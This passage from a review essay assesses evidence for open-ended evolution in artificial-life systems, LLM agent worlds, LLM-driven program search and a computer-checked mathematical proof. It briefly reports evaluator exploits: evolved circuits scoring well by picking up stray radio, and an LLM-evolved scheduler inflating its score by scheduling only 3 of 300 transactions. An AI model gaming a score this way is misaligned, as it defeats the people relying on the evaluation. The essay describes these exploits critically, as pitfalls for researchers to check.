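Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree and say that measuring open-endedness is possible and important. Their observer partly addresses the objection, because its predictions can adapt to behaviour nobody anticipated. But the loss function and the format in which the system's output is recorded cannot adapt. If the recordings list only which molecules exist, an observer may miss a new way of copying.

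López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure, Ω, which they tested on networks of simple on-off switches. Ω is zero for pure noise and for a network that settles into one repeating cycle, and it rises when a network moves between several lasting cycles. Their experiments fix the number of switches in advance, so Ω cannot capture an event that changes which variables matter. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a measure meant to address this gap, syntactic open-endedness, which tests whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate, though someone still has to choose that description.

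### Whether changing the measure makes the claim untestable

If researchers can devise new measures after seeing the results, they can find signs of open-endedness in almost any system. Suppose a system is not innovating, and each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of rising by luck. The chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who reported only that measure would make the system look innovative.

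But the danger depends on the claim. For example, researchers can test whether molecules evolved a defence against parasites even if nobody expected one. They can remove the defence from the molecules, add parasites and see whether the population collapses. They can also design a measure using some runs and apply it to others. If they don't find the same defence in the other runs, it could still be real, since an innovation may depend on a rare sequence of mutations, and the result from the original molecules would still be valid.

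The claim that a system will keep innovating is a prediction, so it needs a test that the system could fail. Researchers can fix the test procedure in advance without specifying what the next innovation will look like. They could continue the run for an agreed time, mix its recordings with ones from a neutral shadow, and ask judges who don't know the source of each recording to look for new mechanisms. If the judges found no more in the real recordings than in the shadow's, the prediction would have failed for that period. The result would still depend on the judges' ability to recognise something new.

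Channon and colleagues describe a procedure that combines five analyses to test for continuing adaptive novelty together with growing complexity. Because the procedure is fixed in advance, it is a stricter test than measures chosen afterwards, and a system can clearly fail it. But Hintze's model appeared to have the same broad qualities, so passing would not by itself establish transformational open-endedness.

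A measure is also weaker evidence of open-endedness once a search optimises it. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) introduces a formula based on how a system's paths diverge at several scales, and uses it to choose the system's parameters. The chosen parameters scored higher than random ones, which shows that the formula can guide a search, but not that the chosen parameters made the system more open-ended.

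## What the evidence shows about transformational open-endedness

A system is transformationally open-ended if it keeps producing adaptive novelties that need new concepts to describe them. We can test any candidate with the same five questions. What description of the system are we comparing its results with? What new thing appeared? Did it help its carriers survive or score well? Did further novelties of comparable depth follow? Did the evaluator change during the run? The last question helps show whether a changing evaluator contributed to the novelties, though the definition doesn't require one.

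### Digital organisms

The natural reference model for Thomas Ray's Tierra covers programs that copy themselves. It has no term for a program that reproduces by using another program's copying code, so describing Tierra's parasites required a new concept. The parasites were adaptive, since they spread at their hosts' expense, and parasites of those parasites later appeared.

Taylor, Bedau and colleagues write in *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a 2015 workshop, that each run of Tierra eventually produced only neutral variations, meaning changes that neither helped nor harmed the programs. Tierra's programs altered the selection pressures on one another, so changing selection pressure was not enough to keep producing new kinds of programs.

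Some workshop participants suspected that such systems only need more time and larger worlds. To test this idea, David Ackley proposed a method called indefinite scalability. When a run reaches a ceiling, researchers enlarge the memory or the population and check whether the ceiling rises. Repeated rises would support the idea, but no finite number of them could prove it. The test would also need to measure whether new kinds of program appear, because a larger memory could hold more variants of the same program.

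Avida is the most widely used world of this kind. Experimenters usually set a list of logic operations and give extra running time to any program that performs one. Programs have evolved complex operations that their ancestor lacked. But any operation on the list is already in the reference model, even if programs reach it in a surprising way. Avida's cooperative strategies and its arms races between hosts and parasites are better candidates for new kinds, though they come from separate experiments with different set-ups and so do not form one continuing process.

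Early results also suggest that fitness in Avida keeps rising without levelling off. The same is true of the *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's group has evolved in the laboratory for tens of thousands of generations. Their fitness follows a curve with no upper limit, yet the experiment became famous for one drastically new phenotype. Fitness can therefore rise steadily for a very long time while few new kinds of organism appear.

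There is stronger evidence of continuing adaptation in Geb, Alastair Channon's world of agents with evolving neural networks. Geb has no fitness function, and an agent's success depends on the other agents. Agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Geb was the first artificial system to reach the most open-ended class under the activity statistics described earlier. At the time of the workshop, it was also the only one to pass a stricter version of the test, which is harder to pass with systems that seem nothing like life.

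But as Geb's runs continued, the evolved behaviours became harder to identify. The statistics indicate that useful novelties kept appearing, but nobody can say whether the later ones were new in kind. If the reference model covers only movement and fighting, describing mimicry might require a new concept, while describing a further refinement of mimicry would not. Channon told the workshop that no system had yet conclusively shown a long sequence of evolved behaviours or artifacts.

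Taylor and colleagues concluded that many of the workshop's examples produced "quantitatively new" adaptations, which belong to a known class of possibilities. They were less sure whether any system had produced adaptations outside every predetermined class. Channon and colleagues summarise Mark Bedau's argument that the field still had few agreed model cases in 2024. They suggest that human culture is a real-world example of open-ended evolution, but it is not an artificial system.

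### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry addresses one possible reason for stagnation, that a system runs out of things to try. It scores patterns with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed but seemingly arbitrary number. The function accepts patterns of any size, so there are always larger ones to try, and larger patterns offer more possibilities. With 1,000 types of cell, there are a million possible rows of two cells and 10³⁰ rows of ten. Sayama calls this growth a "cardinality leap".

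Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review the whole family of models. In the original, particles moved in a continuous space, but it needed a great deal of computation and growth was somewhat bounded. A version without space gave continuing adaptation and growth but little diversity. An early grid version failed to adapt. The current version, Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, uses a square grid and repeats these steps:

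1. Pick two occupied cells at random.
2. Find the connected pattern that each cell belongs to.
3. Compute a hash score for each pattern.
4. Copy the higher-scoring pattern over the other one's location, with a chance that individual cells die or mutate.

In the 2026 experiments, Horiguchi and Sayama varied how far apart two competitors could be and how often the score depended on the pair instead of on each pattern alone. They ran each combination 30 times for 2,000 steps and counted the runs in which populations grew, the cells in each replicating pattern, and the distinct patterns that replicated. Local competition led to larger patterns. A moderate share of pair-dependent scores, around 40%, gave the most distinct patterns, while a very high share kept patterns small.

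Much of this process is built into the simulator, which copies the patterns rather than leaving them to copy themselves. It also favours larger patterns because it picks cells at random, so a pattern of 100 cells is ten times as likely to enter a contest as a pattern of 10. On much larger grids, runaway growth came to dominate some runs, which Horiguchi and Sayama attribute partly to this sampling bias.

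One result does suggest a change in what selection favours. The average hash score rose, then fell as patterns crowded together and interfered with each other, so success no longer depended on the hash score alone. But the hash function never changed, and cells, connected patterns and scores were still enough to describe everything that appeared. Horiguchi and Sayama claim continuing adaptation and growth in complexity, which their measurements support much better than they would support a claim that new kinds appeared.

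### An ear grown in a dish

In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues use a distinction by Peter Cariani that closely matches the one between exploring and transforming. Every device has primitives, the basic things it can sense, do or compute. Most adaptive machines only recombine their primitives, which Cariani calls combinatorial emergence. This is like forming new words from a fixed alphabet. In creative emergence, a device gains a new primitive, which is like adding a letter.

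The cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated the earliest artificial example in 1958. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it drew more current and changed where later threads would grow. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve.

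Pask then played sounds to the dish and supplied more current when its electrical activity responded to them. Structures that happened to be sensitive to vibration therefore grew at the expense of others. After about half a day of training, the dish could tell a tone of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. Pask had chosen sound as the stimulus but had not built a microphone or specified how the threads should detect it.

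Hearing was a new function that needed a concept missing from a description of electrodes, solution and current. It was adaptive because it brought the threads the current they needed to grow. Pask also trained a dish to respond to magnetism, but in each case a person chose the new stimulus and supplied the reward. The dish did not develop further senses by itself.

### Circuits that picked up radio

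Paul Layzell's evolved radio arose by accident. In Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, the goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through about 1,500 electronic switches on a physical board, and tested each circuit directly. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

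score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two thousandths of a second, and k is a constant. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so Layzell gave credit for a strong output even if it was only noise.

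Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves stayed steady enough during the very short test. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very weak signals. Layzell had provided the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors.

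By the standard Layzell cared about, this was metric gaming. But the circuits had also gained a sense that nobody had planned, and that could not be expressed by describing the board as transistors joined by switches. The scoring formula never changed. The physical board made the new sense possible because it had properties that its designers had not used or fully described.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically do the same because its programmers would have to include each stimulus in advance, as with the silent simulated rod described earlier. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, raises the same problem for simulated organisms. This argument is strong for new physical senses but weaker for new kinds in general, because Tierra's parasites evolved entirely in software and also depended on an interaction nobody had specified.

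#### Why two new senses are not a continuing process

By Taylor and colleagues' standard, a single major evolutionary transition is not enough for open-ended evolution. Bird and Layzell knew of only two devices that had built new sensors in this way. The second came more than 40 years after the first, and neither led to another. Once a circuit had picked up the radio signal, the formula rewarded only a stronger or steadier output, so selection did not favor using the signal for anything else.

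The evolution of the mammalian ear is an example of a continuing process. A bone that supported the gills of early fish later propped up the jaw and eventually carried sound. Bird and Layzell quote a textbook summary: "Breathing aids have become feeding aids and finally hearing aids." Each step was an exaptation. Experimenters could try a similar process with the radio by first rewarding circuits that distinguish between two transmitters, then circuits that use the difference to control a motor. However, if people chose every step, the continuing novelty would come partly from them.

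Using a new physical phenomenon is not sufficient for a transformation either, though this standard might seem to avoid the choice of reference model. Taylor suggested in 2021 that we can see innovations either as capturing physical phenomena that nothing had used before or as creating new persistent systems. Radio reception clearly fits the first description, but so do some of Layzell's stranger circuits. One worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because the instrument gave current a path to ground. Another stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Few people would call these dependencies transformations.

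### TerraLingua

Language models offer a much richer medium than a grid of cells, because text can describe almost anything. *TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents in a two-dimensional world where they have to gather food to survive. Agents have limited lifespans, but the texts they write or edit, which the paper calls artifacts, remain for later generations. One agent, running on GPT-5.1, wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Agents can also move, trade energy, send messages, and reproduce, and they differ in their assigned personality traits.

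The system has no overall score. A separate language model, the AI Anthropologist, uses the logs to classify what the agents, groups and artifacts did. Its findings never feed back into the world, so the agents cannot adapt to them. The reported results include cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of artifacts that branch as agents build on earlier ones. Runs developed differently, and some of the differences were traced to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

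Whether any of this is transformational depends almost entirely on the reference model. If the reference model contains only the rules of the world, which cover food, energy, movement and text but not government, then the first attempt at government needs a new concept. But the language model was trained on text about governments, contracts and the division of labour. If the reference model includes that knowledge, the agents applied familiar concepts in a new setting. This second comparison is fairer for judging what the ecology itself added.

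Claims about the agents' survival also need evidence beyond what the agents write. A charter is adaptive if groups that follow it live longer or have more offspring than similar groups without it. Researchers could delete the charter in some copies of a run, replace it with an unrelated text in others, and compare the results. They would need many copies, because runs diverge even without these changes.

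The AI Anthropologist can sort thousands of events, too many for a person to read, but it describes them using concepts it learned from people. It might give something new the nearest familiar label, or mistake a few polite messages for an institution. *TerraLingua* defines open-endedness as the sustained production of new structures that preserve and build on earlier ones. A long series of increasingly elaborate charters would meet that definition without requiring a new concept.

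### How much evolution adds to program search

Before crediting evolution with a discovery in program search, we need to know whether the same language model would have found it through repeated, independent attempts. If so, it depended little on earlier discoveries in the archive.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how the amount of search affects comparisons between evolutionary methods. They ran three methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method and task. On a task about sending data between computing centres, the method EvoX ranked last on a single run and first on the best of 40. Most papers report between one and three runs, so their rankings may not hold for different amounts of search.

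The same group compared evolution with independent sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually give both methods the same number of candidate programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. An equal number of candidates therefore gave evolution about six times as much computation.

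With equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. These margins are probably too low, because there were only enough independent samples to compare against about the first fifth of the evolutionary search. Evolution was still improving at that point, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks.

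One apparent breakthrough came from a fault in the evaluator. A program for scheduling database transactions scored five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the method's advantage fell to 2%.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search strategies on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline always edited the best program so far, which is already a simple form of evolution. The comparison therefore tested whether archives, diversity maps and separate populations improve on this simple evolution, and it cannot show how much evolution adds to independent sampling.

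No strategy reliably beat the baseline across all 12 combinations. The most promising one usually edited the best program but chose a random earlier program a fifth of the time. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 before correcting for the number of strategies tested and 0.678 after. Full versions of OpenEvolve, a popular open-source system, ranked last. Gupta and colleagues raised the average from 84.35% to 85.75% by starting several strategies and moving the budget to those with the best early scores.

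Evolution has clearer advantages on some tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs for managing mobile networks. Evolution kept improving over 64 candidates, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The comparison matched the number of candidates but not the number of tokens used. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) evolved the software around an agent under comparable budgets. It found no advantage over simple repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but gains of 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set of games.

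A newer approach lets the model run the search itself. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent decides which earlier programs to read, what to try and when to change strategy. On 11 mathematical and systems tasks, it matched or beat every earlier system that used the same model. It also improved the best published bound on a problem in mathematical analysis. The evaluator, however, stayed fixed throughout the search.

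All these gains improve a quantity that people had already defined. A better arrangement of Heilbronn's points is a new object, but of the kind the task required. EvoX evolves its own rule for choosing parents, but its advantage on the Heilbronn problem was 28%, compared with 27% for OpenEvolve. These experiments were not designed to detect new concepts, but they do show that a high score from an evolutionary system is poor evidence of open-endedness unless researchers have checked the budget and the evaluator.

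### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest case that a search can make major discoveries without changing its evaluator. A proof checker applies the same logical rules to every proof, and it does not saturate because there are always harder theorems to prove. A search can exploit a badly written theorem statement, but it cannot get an invalid proof accepted by making it more persuasive.

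Program search had already produced results under fixed evaluators. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention that FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, and that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can blow up, meaning they produce infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

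This result is far more important than anything Tierra or Geb produced, but it may not be a transformational novelty, because a new proof can consist entirely of existing concepts. Mathematicians had the concept of blow-up long before the search, and people had already posed the problem, so any new concept would have to be in the method. Évariste Galois's work on which equations have solutions in terms of roots, for example, introduced ideas about groups that mathematicians later used throughout mathematics.

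The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, an important idea came from outside the search. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the method themselves, but it could still be a new combination of known techniques.

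The reported result does not show whether the search produced a new concept. A definition from the proof would have a good claim to be one if people later used it to solve unrelated problems and could not easily replace it with older terms. The proof checker cannot test for this, because it accepts trivial theorems as readily as profound ones. To show a continuing process, the search would also have to produce more such concepts, and preferably choose some of its own problems.

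### The reported plateau in co-evolution

Zong and colleagues report in their survey that co-evolution, whether among agents or between agents and their environments, improves performance in most settings, but that the gains shrink as systems approach a plateau. They suggest that changing the evolution mechanism itself might get past the plateau.

The way they combined the results affects how much this can show. They took curves from published papers, reading some values from the plots, and rescaled each one:

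scaled gain = (current score − starting score) / (highest score − starting score)

They also rescaled every run to length 1, averaged the curves within each paper, and weighted all papers equally. They left out runs that never improved.

Suppose one system scores 20, 30, 40 and 50, while another scores 20, 40, 45 and 46. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curves are 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 0, 0.77, 0.96, 1. Their average rises by 0.55, then 0.26, then 0.19, so it appears to approach a plateau even though the first system never slowed down. Any run that was still improving when its researchers stopped also ends near 1, so the average cannot show how much more the run could have improved.

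Diminishing gains are still plausible, since many benchmarks have a maximum score and easy improvements tend to come first. But a plateau in performance is weak evidence that a system has stopped producing new kinds of strategies, because it could keep inventing ones that score equally well. A system could also raise its score indefinitely by refining a single strategy. POET and the models in *Environment Duels* likewise produced many new challenges, but neither was shown to keep producing new concepts.

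The averaged curves also do not test the proposed remedy. The Red Queen Gödel Machine did replace its evaluators, but it produced better or worse examples of familiar things, such as papers, proofs and coding agents.

### The cases compared

None of these cases combines a clear need for new concepts, evidence that the novelties were adaptive, and a continuing supply of them. The table answers the five questions.

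| Case | Reference model | What appeared | Adaptive? | Did new kinds keep coming? | Did the evaluator change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Parasites, then their parasites | Yes | No | No written score; selection pressure changed |
| Avida | Self-copying programs and rewarded operations | Complex operations, cooperation | Yes | Not shown within one run | Rewards usually fixed; other organisms could change the pressure |
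| Geb | Agents with evolving neural networks | Following, fleeing, mimicry | Yes, by activity statistics | Adaptation continued; new kinds unclear | No written score; selection pressure changed |
| Hash Chemistry | Connected patterns of cells | Larger and more varied patterns | Yes | No new concept needed | Hash function fixed; crowding changed the pressure |
| Pask's ear | Electrodes, solution and current | Sensitivity to sound | Yes | No | Pask chose what to reward |
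| Evolved radio | Transistors and switches | Radio reception | Yes, by its score | No | No |
| TerraLingua | World rules, or the model's prior knowledge | Norms, attempts at government, linked texts | Plausible | Unclear | No overall score; artifacts changed the pressure |
| Program search | The task and its score | Better programs | Yes, after checks for exploits | Not shown | Usually not |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Existing mathematics | A major new proof | Yes, it passed the checker | One result; new concept not established | No |
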